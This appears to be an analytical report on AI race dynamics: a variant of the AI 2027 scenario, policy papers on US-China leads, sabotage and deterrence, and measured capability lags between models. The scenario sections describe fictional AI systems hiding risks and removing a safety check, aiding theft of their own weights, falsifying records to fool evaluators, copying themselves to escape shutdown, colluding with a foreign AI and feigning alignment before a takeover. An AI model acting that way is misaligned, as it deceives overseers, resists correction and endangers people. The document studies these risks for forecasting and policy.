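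A hospital network then asks Neuro-2 to update software that helps dispense medicines. Neuro-2 removes a rarely used safety check to make the software faster, and four intensive-care patients die after the system lets extra doses through. NeuroMorph's records show that the model had identified the risk but had not reported it. Its training had given the highest reward for speed.

NeuroMorph withdraws the model and raises the share of its compute devoted to safety from 4 to 9 percent. Elaris devotes 7 percent and OpenBrain 3 percent. Congress requires the companies to give the Department of Energy their best models for security tests and provides $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI.

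Elaris has an advantage in compute but falls further behind OpenBrain over the summer because its more cautious approach, readable reasoning, is less efficient. Meanwhile, NeuroMorph has improved its methods for detecting deception in a model's internal activity. Elaris uses that research to train Elara-3, which reasons in neuralese without the bad behaviour of the earlier attempt. The one-month gap applies only to the start of the year. Veld says OpenBrain's lead grows after that but gives no later figure.

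### A second theft and a change of leader

In September OpenBrain develops Agent-4, which has long-term goals of its own and knows the company may shut it down. Agent-4 does much of OpenBrain's cybersecurity work, and it lets the next Chinese attempt to steal its weights succeed. Nobody at OpenBrain notices, and the hackers do not know they had help.

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain protects Agent-4 by limiting outgoing data, but this defence is much weaker if the model helps to run it. RAND's security levels rank human attackers, so a company could reach a high level and still be exposed to theft aided by its own model.

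DeepCent asks Deep-1 to study the stolen model. Deep-1 is also misaligned, and the two secretly agree to work together. Deep-1 learns so much from Agent-4 that DeepCent renames it Deep-2.

In October a whistleblower reveals OpenBrain's doubts about Agent-4. Elaris and NeuroMorph had already discussed joining forces to beat OpenBrain, and they now merge under the Elaris name. NeuroMorph's shareholders receive 40 percent of the new company, which keeps Elara-3 as its only leading model.

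The president orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to test each other under the Department of Energy's supervision. In a week they run hundreds of tests that people would have needed months to design. Elara-3 grows more confident that Agent-4 is working against its developers. But Agent-4 has altered its own records and draws attention to anything suspicious in Elara-3's behaviour, so the human experts find the results ambiguous. They conclude that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned, and that further training probably could not correct a model that protects its goals. The president orders OpenBrain to shut down Agent-4 and allows Elaris to keep running Elara-3 under strict controls.

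DeepCent also stops using Agent-4 as a precaution, but by then Deep-2 is nearly as capable. Because the US has given up its best model, it falls behind China for the first time in early November. In response, the president uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris. In *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending, compute instead moves from the trailing companies to OpenBrain.

Elaris now has more than 300,000 automated researchers improving Elara-3. In the full story, it spends 20 percent of its compute on alignment and control. In the scenario's summary, the figure is 20 percent of the whole country's AI compute, which would be more. By December the US is narrowly ahead again.

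### The settlement

Before DeepCent froze it, Agent-4 copied itself to computers elsewhere. In November it publishes its weights and offers its services to the leaders of several dozen countries, claiming that the US shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. The US threatens to punish any government that runs Agent-4. It sets aside 15 percent of its AI compute for governments that let American inspectors into their large data centres, and gives its closest allies limited votes on the committee that oversees Elaris. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse to sign the deal. They start using Agent-4, and it gains control of some of their weapons.

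On 4 December Iran attacks an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates with drones. Russia and China warn that further American progress could justify a nuclear response. Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 percent and expect Elara-3 to surpass them soon, so they offer it a deal. Deep-2 will get half of space, Agent-4 a quarter, and Elara-3 the last quarter on behalf of the US and its allies. The two misaligned systems get more than they could expect from their strength alone because they are willing to risk a war, while Elara-3 and the people it represents would rather accept a smaller share.

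The White House agrees. Governments publicly sign an arms control treaty. At first they enforce it by shutting down about 90 percent of the world's AI compute and disconnecting the remaining chips from each other so that nobody can train new models. The three AI systems also design Consensus-1, which will enforce both the treaty and the secret division of space. By the end of 2028 it runs on most of the world's AI chips, and a speed limit on AI research replaces the ban. In later decades Elara-3 helps overthrow China's government and other authoritarian regimes, and the remaining countries join an American-led world government.

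Veld thinks the deal could plausibly have collapsed into a world war. He had it hold largely because that was easier to model, so he is not predicting that such deals usually work. Kokotajlo found the sequence "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", but he has often seen similar events in the project's tabletop exercises. He thought the US might instead have kept racing and won everything.

### Which change caused what

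Some of these events depend on the close race, and others on Agent-4's resistance or the smaller changes. AI Futures Project discusses only some of these links, so parts of the table are inferences.

| Event | Depends on close rivals? | Depends on Agent-4 resisting? | Smaller changes that contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early sale of strong models, hospital deaths | Yes | No | None |
| A mostly aligned rival model, Elara-3 | Yes | No | Easier alignment |
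| Merger of Elaris and NeuroMorph | Yes | No | None |
| Shutdown of Agent-4 | Partly, since another model is available | No | More competent government |
| Second theft and China's lead | No | Yes | None |
| Transfer of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris | Yes | Partly, since China's lead makes it urgent | More competent government |
| Spread of Agent-4 to other countries | No | Yes | Stronger persuasion |
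| Division of space | Partly, since Elara-3 bargains for the US | Yes | Stronger persuasion |

Five assumptions can each take an old or a new value, which gives 32 combinations. *AI 2027* uses one combination and Veld's story uses another, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of close rivals. Scenarios based on two of the unwritten combinations would help most to isolate it.

In one version, the rivals are close but Agent-4 does not resist. China never gets Agent-4, so DeepCent has to continue with what it built from Agent-2. The US gives up Agent-4 but can immediately use Elara-3, which is already running, so it might never lose its lead. In *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending, by contrast, OpenBrain needs until January to build an aligned model as capable as the one it shut down.

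In the other case, Agent-4 resists but OpenBrain has no close rival. China gains Agent-4's help while the US goes back to older models. By December the US would probably have no trusted model close to Deep-2's level and would have to either bargain from a weaker position or risk using a model it did not trust.

Close rivals help the US in both cases, but only if Elara-3 really is aligned. Veld says he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the project, which is partly why Elaris succeeds. If Elara-3 had also been hiding its goals, the president would have shut down one misaligned model and given most of its compute to another.

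The ending also does not show that close rivals do harm. People end up with a quarter of space, whereas in the slowdown ending the aligned American AI gets most of it. The result is worse even though alignment is easier and the government is more competent. The most likely reason is Agent-4's resistance, which leaves the US to deal with a second hostile AI, hosted by a dozen countries.

Veld was surprised that his ending was so similar to the slowdown ending. He had tried an ending without Consensus-1 and another in which Consensus-1 protected the interests of many nations, but both had problems. He does not know whether the similarity reflects something real or his lack of imagination, since he took the idea of Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*.

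This version keeps the dates fixed, but close rivals could also change them. Three evenly matched companies might spend more and reach each stage sooner, or they might split the available chips and researchers and reach each stage later.

### What readers disputed

Several readers of AI Futures Project's blog thought the scenario made the public and the government too competent. One argued that four deaths in a hospital would be in the news for a day, and guessed that an AI would have to kill about 10,000 people to change policy. Even then, the reader expected people to demand a general slowdown rather than alignment research. Veld replied that job losses and experience with better models also alarm the public in his story, and that the boldest measures come from the president, whose defence and intelligence advisers tend to be ahead of Congress. But he gave the reader's view considerable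 weight. If the reader is right, releasing strong models early causes accidents without improving oversight, and a close race loses one of its main benefits.

Another reader doubted that the US would shut Agent-4 down. This reader thought a government with such a powerful cyberweapon would announce a shutdown but secretly keep the weights for its own use. That would leave a misaligned model running inside the government, though it would not undo the transfer of compute to Elaris.

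A third objection was that countries losing the race might destroy chip factories, even if doing so hurt them too. Veld had estimated in a longer draft that sabotage would slow AI progress by about 10 percent. He thought cyberattacks that damage chips would achieve more than bombing factories, because bombing would provoke a stronger reaction. He found an attack on Taiwan plausible and had considered writing a separate scenario about it. The reader still thought 10 percent was too low, because there were many other targets, such as power supplies and employees.

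One reader also criticized the final bargain because Agent-4 and Deep-2 have to reveal hidden weapons to make their threat credible. Veld answered that they plan to attack at once if Elara-3 refuses, so Elara-3 would have little time to use the information. The same reader asked why other countries would sign a treaty without knowing why the US was giving up its advantage. Veld thought they would be suspicious but would sign anyway, because their alternatives are war or American dominance and because every AI adviser is urging them to accept. The second reason depends on the extra persuasive power he gave the AI systems.

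One reader asked why Deep-1 trusts the more capable Agent-4 so quickly. Veld replied that Deep-1 expects to lose without help because the US has far more compute. He added that DeepCent's staff trust Deep-1 more than an American model and would probably shut Agent-4 down if Deep-1 asked. He agreed that a slower, more cautious partnership would make more sense and said he had shortened this part to save space.

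The reader's more basic objection was that the story never explains why a misaligned AI would want power. The reader found the hospital accident believable because today's models do ignore instructions and cut corners, but plotting with a foreign AI seemed a different kind of behaviour. Veld told another reader that almost any goal gives a very capable system reasons to avoid shutdown and gain resources. Much of the second half of the story depends on this theoretical argument.

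Another reader wanted the scenario to name real companies, because each would behave differently in the lead and the result might also depend on which companies came second and third. The story supports this, since Elaris and NeuroMorph both start one month behind, but Elaris ends up with the trusted model because it made a different choice about readable reasoning.

### Whether close rivals make the outcome safer

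If the leading company has to stop, a close domestic rival limits how much of its lead the country loses. Suppose OpenBrain leads Elaris by one month and China's DeepCent by two. If OpenBrain shuts down its best model, Elaris becomes the American leader, and the US is still one month ahead of China. If the next American company were six months behind, as in *AI 2027*, China would take the lead. A government may therefore find it easier to stop the leading company when another domestic company is close behind.

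Having more companies also raises the chance that at least one of them solves alignment. Suppose, for illustration, that each company has a 30 percent chance of producing an aligned model. With three independent companies, the chance of at least one aligned model rises from 30 to 66 percent, and the chance of at least one misaligned model rises from 70 to 97 percent. In practice the companies would not be fully independent, because they use similar methods and borrow each other's research, as Elaris does.

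The extra chances are useful only if people can tell which model to trust. If the government chose one of the three at random, its chance of picking an aligned one would still be 30 percent. A rival's model may help people choose, because it can run tests that they could not design. But Agent-4 confuses those tests and also conspires with Deep-1, so using a model from a different developer would not by itself rule out collusion.

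The AI Futures Project is unsure what effect having more kinds of AI would have. Veld thinks an aligned system has an advantage because it can tell the truth, whereas a false story eventually fails. The aligned system may also have the support of people and the use of their compute. A misaligned system can break laws, act without permission and attack wherever attack is easier than defence. In the scenario, the aligned side does better largely because the US has more compute.

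He is clearer that early release helps, because people learn what the models can do and demand more oversight. In his story, though, they learn it from an accident that kills four people, and a worse accident could kill far more.

The main argument on the other side is that a shorter lead leaves less time for safety work. In *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending, OpenBrain's safety work takes about three months. A company that started one month ahead and paused for that long would end up two months behind if its rivals kept going at the same pace. In the game by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader also has less room for safety when the runner-up is closer.

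Veld agrees that a closer race pushes companies to spend less on alignment, but he gives this little weight in the story because OpenBrain already spends only 3 percent on it in *AI 2027*. His scenario therefore does not really test the strongest reason to fear close rivals. Elaris and NeuroMorph spend two to three times OpenBrain's share, one to protect its reputation and the other after a fatal accident. Customers might reward safety, but a company that feared falling behind could just as easily have kept its share at 3 percent.

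Close rivals also give a thief more targets. If three models are within a month of each other, stealing any of them is almost as good as stealing the best. If a spy agency had an independent 20 percent chance of success at each company, it would have a 49 percent chance of stealing at least one model. Veld mentions Chinese spies in all three companies, but both thefts in his scenario are from OpenBrain, so the extra targets never affect the plot.

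A larger lead might not improve safety much. According to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), an article in Hungarian, Kokotajlo asked an audience of about 100 people how far ahead of its rivals a company would be when it fully automated its AI research. Around 40 percent of the audience worked at leading AI companies. The typical answer was three months, and people expected the company to give up only a third of that for safety. A show of hands at a talk is weak evidence, but it suggests that even a company with a three-month lead would slow down for only one month. If a company with a one-month lead gave up the same share, it would slow down for about ten days.

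Close rivals thus seem more useful after someone has found a dangerous model than before. They give the government a possible replacement for the leader, but they leave each company less time to check its own work. In Veld's story, close rivals help because NeuroMorph and Elaris choose to spend more on safety and because the government stops the leader in time.

The AI Futures Project has since moved further from the idea of a dominant company. In July 2026 it published its next large scenario, *AI 2040*, which is mainly a recommendation rather than a prediction. The group does not expect the winner of an unrestricted race "to have much of a lead" or to slow down on its own. *AI 2040* proposes that the US and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, make AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up. Under this agreement, companies would still have close rivals but much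 less pressure to race them.

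## Scenarios in which governments set the size of the lead

In *AI 2040*, the US and China agree to let other companies catch up with the leaders. *2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, recommends almost the opposite. It describes two versions of 2028 that differ mainly in whether the US government acted in time to widen the country's lead over China.

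In one version, the government tightens its controls on advanced chips and stops Chinese companies from distilling American models. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is still growing. China has nothing comparable to that year's best American models until 2029 or 2030.

In the other version, the government leaves gaps in its controls or loosens them, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China makes up for its slightly weaker models by deploying them faster in its economy and armed forces and selling cheap AI services abroad. According to the paper's introduction, Chinese companies might even overtake American ones, but they do not in the scenario.

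In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that the United States led China by "at least several months". If China is a few months behind in 2028, it will therefore have kept its place or gained a little. Only the scenario with the large lead departs much from the recent past.

### From chips to a lasting lead

A company with more chips can train larger models and run more experiments. More experiments lead to better algorithms, which get more out of every chip. Once AI systems do much of the research, more chips can also run more AI researchers, and each model helps build the next. Anthropic concludes that an advantage in compute grows into an advantage in algorithms and then into a durable lead.

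Its evidence is strongest on the chips themselves. It cites an analysis of chipmakers' plans that projects Huawei's output of computing power will fall to 2 percent of Nvidia's in 2027. Epoch AI's estimates similarly show Huawei falling further behind. Another study estimated that with tighter controls the US would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Executives at leading Chinese AI companies have also said that a shortage of chips holds them back.

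The evidence that chips produce a lasting lead is weaker, because Chinese companies have stayed close with far less compute. Anthropic says they did this through talent, smuggled chips, data centres in other countries and distillation. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* gave more credit to published research, which neither chip controls nor action against distillation would stop.

The paper does not explain how it arrives at a lead of 12 to 24 months, but a rough calculation shows what that would require. Suppose China is six months behind in mid-2026 and American companies progress at a steady pace for the next two years.

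| China's pace, as a share of America's | China's lag in mid-2028 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 6 months |
| 75% | 12 months |
| 50% | 18 months |
| 25% | 24 months |

The new policies would have to cut China's pace by at least a quarter almost immediately. That is possible if compute matters as much as Anthropic believes. If a country's pace rose with the square root of its compute, an 11-to-1 disadvantage would hold China to 30 percent of America's pace and leave it 23 months behind. But this calculation assumes that American research does not speed up, and Anthropic expects it to. Faster American research would shorten the lag in months even as the research gap grew, as happened with OpenBrain and DeepCent.

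### Whether a large lead would help with safety

Anthropic argues that a close race makes companies release models without careful testing and makes governments reluctant to regulate them. It adds that Chinese companies take fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety evaluation results as of last year. A US government testing centre found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models.

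A lead over China would not end the race between American companies, and in the favourable scenario several of them are still competing at the frontier. As Aschenbrenner pointed out, they would have to coordinate before they could use any of that lead to work on safety.

Anthropic also says that safety talks with China have the best prospects when the US is far ahead, because the US then has more leverage. This is a plausible reason for China to make concessions, but the paper gives no example of a similar negotiation and does not explain why the US would still want a deal. In *AI 2027*'s race ending, China offers unprecedented concessions when it is three months behind, and the US turns them down because it is winning.

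The company would gain from the policies it proposes. Chip controls slow its Chinese competitors, laws against distillation protect its models from cheap imitation, and government support for American AI exports would bring it customers. That is a reason to want independent evidence for its claims, especially for the lead of 12 to 24 months.

Critics of export controls worry that the controls will push China to build its own chip industry sooner. Anthropic replies that China was spending heavily on chips years before the controls and still cannot make enough good ones. Critics also object that scarcity forces Chinese companies to invent more efficient methods. Anthropic answers that these methods have not yet made up for the missing chips, and that finding new ones also takes compute. Both replies rely on results so far and would be weaker if Chinese chip production grew faster than expected.

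Other critics object to treating AI as a contest between countries at all. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that governments put speed ahead of control because they believe whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Anthropic warns that calling the competition a "race" can suggest a finish line that does not exist, but it also writes of a "race for global AI leadership" and calls 2026 a likely "breakaway opportunity" for the US.

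In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the disagreement depends on how much a country thinks it would lose if superintelligence escaped human control. If the expected loss is large enough, a mutual halt is in each country's interest, even if neither is far ahead. The paper finds signs that governments increasingly see the loss as large. In both of Anthropic's scenarios, by contrast, people stay in control of the AI, and the danger comes from which people control it.

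### Sabotage as a limit on the lead

In Anthropic's favourable scenario, America's overwhelming advantage deters aggression. By contrast, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals will sabotage any country's attempt to dominate the others through AI. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and they think it already describes relations between the AI superpowers.

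*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes how sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and tampering with models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. The threat of sabotage alone might make governments hold back their own projects. Rivals could make that threat because they fear that the leader will gain a strategic advantage, or that it will build an AI that nobody can control.

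If deterrence under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) works, no project gets far enough ahead to dominate, however many chips it has. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM has an advantage over an ordinary race, in which each side tries to slow only the other. Under MAIM both sides slow down, so neither has to cut corners to keep up.

Each side must be able to see what the other is doing and to damage it, but both conditions are doubtful. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* points out that companies develop AI inside commercial data centres, which makes its development much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* asks how vulnerable a large, state-backed project would be to hackers. If it could withstand cyberattacks and other sabotage, its rivals could threaten it only with missiles, and the situation would become dangerously unstable.

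Better security could make an attack more violent. In an invented example, domination by the leader counts as a loss of 1, and a trailing country sees a 90 percent chance of being dominated unless it acts.

| Choice | Cost of the conflict | Remaining chance of domination | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 90% | 0.90 |
| Cyberattack on a project with weak security | 0.05 | 50% | 0.55 |
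| Cyberattack on a project with strong security | 0.05 | 88% | 0.93 |
| Missile attack | 0.30 | 30% | 0.60 |

The cyberattack is a rival's best choice if the leader's security is weak. If security is strong, the cyberattack is worse than doing nothing, and the missile attack becomes the best choice. If the lead were smaller and the chance of domination only 25 percent, the missile attack would do more harm than it could possibly prevent. The level 5 security that Dean describes would protect a lead from theft but might also leave rivals with only the most dangerous way to stop the leader.

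The leading country can also make threats. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the US commit in advance to specific responses, such as sanctions, if another country steals model weights or attacks American AI infrastructure. It proposes a detailed, mostly classified policy and a shorter, vaguer public statement, and it calls the lack of such a strategy a significant gap. If these threats worked, they would protect the American project from the sabotage that MAIM depends on.

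The size of the lead also affects whether rivals would risk sabotage. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a think-tank analysis of deterrence and artificial superintelligence (ASI), begins with whether China expects American superintelligence to bring down the Communist Party or end China's status as a great power. It argues that the US would not automatically achieve either by reaching superintelligence a week earlier, and that China is unlikely to lose its position if its systems stay nearly as good as American ones. On this reasoning, China would have little reason for sabotage in Anthropic's unfavourable scenario, but a strong reason in its favourable one, where the American lead is large and growing.

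### Why a trailing country might start a war

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) applies the same logic but describes a worse outcome, in which AI progress is fast and countries fail to agree on limits. Once AI has automated the main bottlenecks in AI research, whoever has the best AI also improves it fastest, so the leader's advantage can only grow, until it becomes decisive. Countries that are behind may realise that they will lose everything unless they act immediately.

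The race then ends when a superpower gains permanent dominance, a trailing superpower attacks the leader's AI programme and starts a major war, or people lose control of the AI.

The leader's advantage can shrink as well as grow. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, it can shrink if each improvement makes the next one harder to find and a follower can steal or copy what it lacks. A country that expected to catch up would have little reason to attack, but a government that wrongly believed the lead would last could start a war over it.

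Historians have long linked war to shifts in power, an idea that *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* traces back to Thucydides in ancient Greece. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) applies it to AI, arguing that a small American lead could grow much larger and that rivals might risk nuclear war to avoid a threat to their sovereignty.

Being able to see a rival's progress has opposite effects in these arguments. MAIM depends on each side seeing the other's progress, so that it can step in before the gap grows too wide. In *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, seeing the leader's progress convinces a trailing country to go to war. Both could be right at different times. Early warning allows a limited response while low-effort sabotage still works, but after that a country would conclude from the same information that it has one last chance to stop the leader.

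A leader might therefore try to hide its progress. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that the US could race without risking an attack only if it misled its rivals about its progress, which would be hard given that even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union. Leaks would also help rivals keep pace, which would defeat the project's purpose but remove some of the reason to attack it.

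Smaller countries have little control over the size of the lead. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay a superpower's project by withholding chips or chipmaking equipment, but *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* forecasts that the superpowers would replace these supplies within a few years. A smaller nuclear power could threaten to use its weapons, but it would struggle to define exactly which AI work it would not tolerate, and it could not carry out the threat gradually.

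Many countries would probably ally with a superpower and hope that it wins, which the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". Their ally would have to finish first, keep control of its AI, avoid a war and then respect their independence. If each had an independent 70 percent chance, all four would happen only 24 percent of the time. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, American allies share in the growth and help set the rules. The scenario assumes that the US treats them well once it no longer needs them.

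### Five scenarios from Europe

*The future of AI*, published in July 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, presents five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios combine different answers to whether AI research speeds itself up and whether one actor dominates or many compete. The lead provokes a war in only one of the ten endings. An invented American company, FrontierAI, appears in all five scenarios, and in two of them it has a named Chinese rival, UnboundAI.

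| Scenario | Who leads, and by how much | What governments do | The two endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | FrontierAI; in one ending an American rival catches up in four months | Europe invests heavily; in one ending the US, EU and China ban the open release of large models | AI becomes cheap and useful, or AI-aided crime spreads |
| Big AI | A few American companies; China is more than a year behind by early 2027 | The US restricts chip exports and open models, and the EU resists | A lively market, or companies powerful enough to put pressure on Europe |
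| Diplomacy | FrontierAI; the scenario gives no lag for China | The US and China limit the release of stronger models but allow companies to develop them internally | A licensing treaty, or a pause that starts to break down |
| Arms race | The US; China draws level by June 2027 after a theft, then falls somewhat behind | Both run secret projects that combine their companies' work | A war over Taiwan, or a truce under nuclear threat |
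| Take-off | FrontierAI; UnboundAI answers its best public model after two months | Both support their leading companies with money, data and chips | AI-run prosperity, or an AI takeover |

The researchers chose these scenarios partly for variety, so that policymakers could test their plans against very different futures. The share of endings that involve war therefore can't be used to estimate how likely war is. The scenarios are more useful for examining why China's reaction varies among them.

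In Big AI and Arms race, China's reaction depends less on how far behind it is than on what it thinks the US will soon be able to do with AI. In Big AI, China is more than a year behind, roughly the lead that Anthropic hopes for. It spends heavily on chips but does not start an arms race, because AI is valuable to business but not decisive in war. In Arms race, China is only somewhat behind in early 2028, but its leader is desperate because he expects the US to have superhuman AI before 2029 and fears that it could intercept China's nuclear missiles or disable them before launch.

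Sabotage also fails to hold the leader back in Arms race. In February 2028 an American cyberattack cuts much of the power to China's main AI site and delays its work by a month. China attacks the power grids near American data centres, but backup generators limit the damage. MAIM requires both sides to be vulnerable; if only the follower is, sabotage increases the lead.

In July 2028 China publicly offers a joint pause on military AI and ties the offer to its plans for Taiwan. The US refuses because it could not check whether China was complying. In one ending, Chinese troops land in Taiwan a month later, and the war spreads to data centres in both countries. In the other, China blockades the island and threatens nuclear action, and the US agrees to pause some military programmes. The lead is the same in both endings, so whether the result is war or an uneasy truce depends on how far each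 leader is willing to go.

Take-off shows the risk of a small lead. UnboundAI releases competing models two days after FrontierAI releases its open model, although that model is already five months out of date inside FrontierAI. American officials give up hope of a decisive advantage, and the two countries do not go to war. But both governments refuse to accept any delay that might give a rival a six-month advantage, so safety work keeps falling behind. In the worse ending, AI systems that had only pretended to share human goals take over in 2032.

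In Diplomacy, cooperation comes more from an accident than from anyone's lead. A FrontierAI model copies itself to rented servers and collects about $140,000, mostly through scams. This alarms the public, and governments start funding joint safety research, but neither the US nor China will stop internal development because each fears domination by the other. The scenario is some evidence that safety talks don't require a large lead, though it is only a story that the researchers found plausible.

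### Does a bigger lead calm rivals or alarm them?

| Work | Effect of a bigger American lead on rivals | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Deters aggression and makes China readier to cooperate | China adapts to falling behind |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Provokes sabotage that stops the lead from growing | Rivals can see the project and damage it |
| *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* | Can provoke a war | The leader's advantage keeps growing and rivals can see it |
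| Centre for Future Generations | Little reaction in Big AI, an attack or blockade in Arms race | Depends on whether AI could soon decide a war |

Part of the disagreement is about timing. A country may accept the best terms it can get once it has lost any chance of winning, as Anthropic expects, but it has the strongest reason to attack earlier, when it can still do damage but expects to become helpless. The US would have to pass through that earlier period to reach a secure lead of 24 months, and Anthropic's scenarios skip from 2026 to 2028.

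The leader could also try to reassure other countries about its advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers writing respect for their sovereignty into the rules that govern how American models behave, using hardware to prevent AI systems from having certain capabilities, and limiting who in the government may use them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues' war game supports trying this before the most powerful systems exist. *The Manhattan Trap* notes that the losing side in the game felt justified in attacking partly because no treaty protected its independence afterwards.

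Such promises would help only if rivals could check them. A country can inspect a data centre more easily than it can check how a model will behave in a crisis, and the leader could change the model's rules after it had won. The US refused the pause in Arms race for a similar reason, since it had no reliable way to verify it.

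## Measured gaps between companies and between countries

Researchers measure how many months companies and countries lag behind one another by giving their released models the same tests. In most overall measurements from 2026, the best Chinese models were six to eight months behind the best American ones, close to the six months that *AI 2027* assumed. The gaps between American companies have been smaller, at least in the models they release.

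### American companies

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. By June 2026, first place had changed hands 17 times, and the median leading model had held it for about seven weeks.

A model's time at the top does not measure the lag between companies. Suppose two companies, North and South, take turns releasing a slightly better model every seven weeks. First place changes every seven weeks, and the company in second place is never more than seven weeks behind. Now suppose North releases a better model every seven weeks while South is a year behind. Each model still leads for only seven weeks, but North never loses first place. The count of 17 is of models, so a company adds to the total when it replaces its own best model.

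Release dates give a better estimate of the lag. The table uses scores and dates that Epoch AI published for 2025 and treats scores within one point of each other as equal, as Epoch does.

| Rival's model | Release date | OpenAI model it matched or passed | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 June | o3 (16 April) | 1.6 months |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | o3 | 2.8 months |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September | o3 | 5.5 months |
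| Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November | GPT-5 (7 August) | 3.4 months |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November | GPT-5 | 3.6 months |

*AI 2027* puts OpenBrain's American rivals three to nine months behind it. Three of these five lags fall in the lower half of that range, and two are under three months. The version with close rivals assumes a lag of one month, shorter than all five. The leader also changed during the year. Gemini 3 Pro scored four points above GPT-5, which put OpenAI behind.

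The index is too imprecise to detect a lead as short as one month. Its error range for Gemini 2.5 Pro runs from 144 to 149 points. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so those five points represent more than four months of progress.

### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models are those whose weights the developer publishes. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on Epoch AI's index. In October 2025, Epoch had put the gap at three months and around 7 points.

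The two figures for 2026, a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points, seem inconsistent, because gaining 8 points at 14 points a year would take about seven months. Part of the explanation is that the leader improves in jumps. If a new closed model scores five points more than the last one, an open model that had just caught up is immediately five points behind, even though its new lag has only begun. Four months is therefore a fair measure of the calendar lag, but catching up could take longer.

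A software developer's June 2026 analysis, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), makes the same distinction using another index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It calculates that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a closed model that was 3.4 months older, with both scoring about 51. But the best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

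The lag also depends on the skill being tested. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models were about seven months behind on an Epoch test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

### China

Nearly all leading Chinese models have open weights and the best American ones are closed, so the gap between the countries resembles the gap between open and closed models. Epoch AI has estimated the gap between the countries for every day since 2023. It takes the best Chinese model on a given day and measures how long it has been since the best American model was no better, again treating scores within one point as equal. Up to December 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14 months. The 14-month lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

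By this method, the lag grows by one day every day until a better Chinese model appears. Between late July and December 2025, Chinese companies released several models that scored about 145, but none passed o3, which OpenAI had released in April. By December the measured lag had reached about eight months, much longer than it would have been in July.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a method from educational testing. It treats models as students and test questions as exam questions. Each model i has an ability θ and each question j has a difficulty δ, and the chance of a correct answer is

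p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, giving equal weight to five fields: cyber, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it similar to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier (CAISI, 2026).

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on CAISI's scale, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then the newest American model, scored 1,260. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times DeepSeek's odds. On a task that DeepSeek would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

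CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag for the next leading Chinese model, which came out in June. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested both models in July, but only on cyber tasks. The main tests in its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* are 70 short tasks and a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

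| Tester | Chinese model | What it tested | Closest American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Network attack | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | At least 7 months |
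| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

Overall, UK AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for the open-weight models it tested through most of 2025. It gives the network attack less weight because it has fewer tests of that kind and because a model might get stuck simply because it is weak at long tasks in general. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

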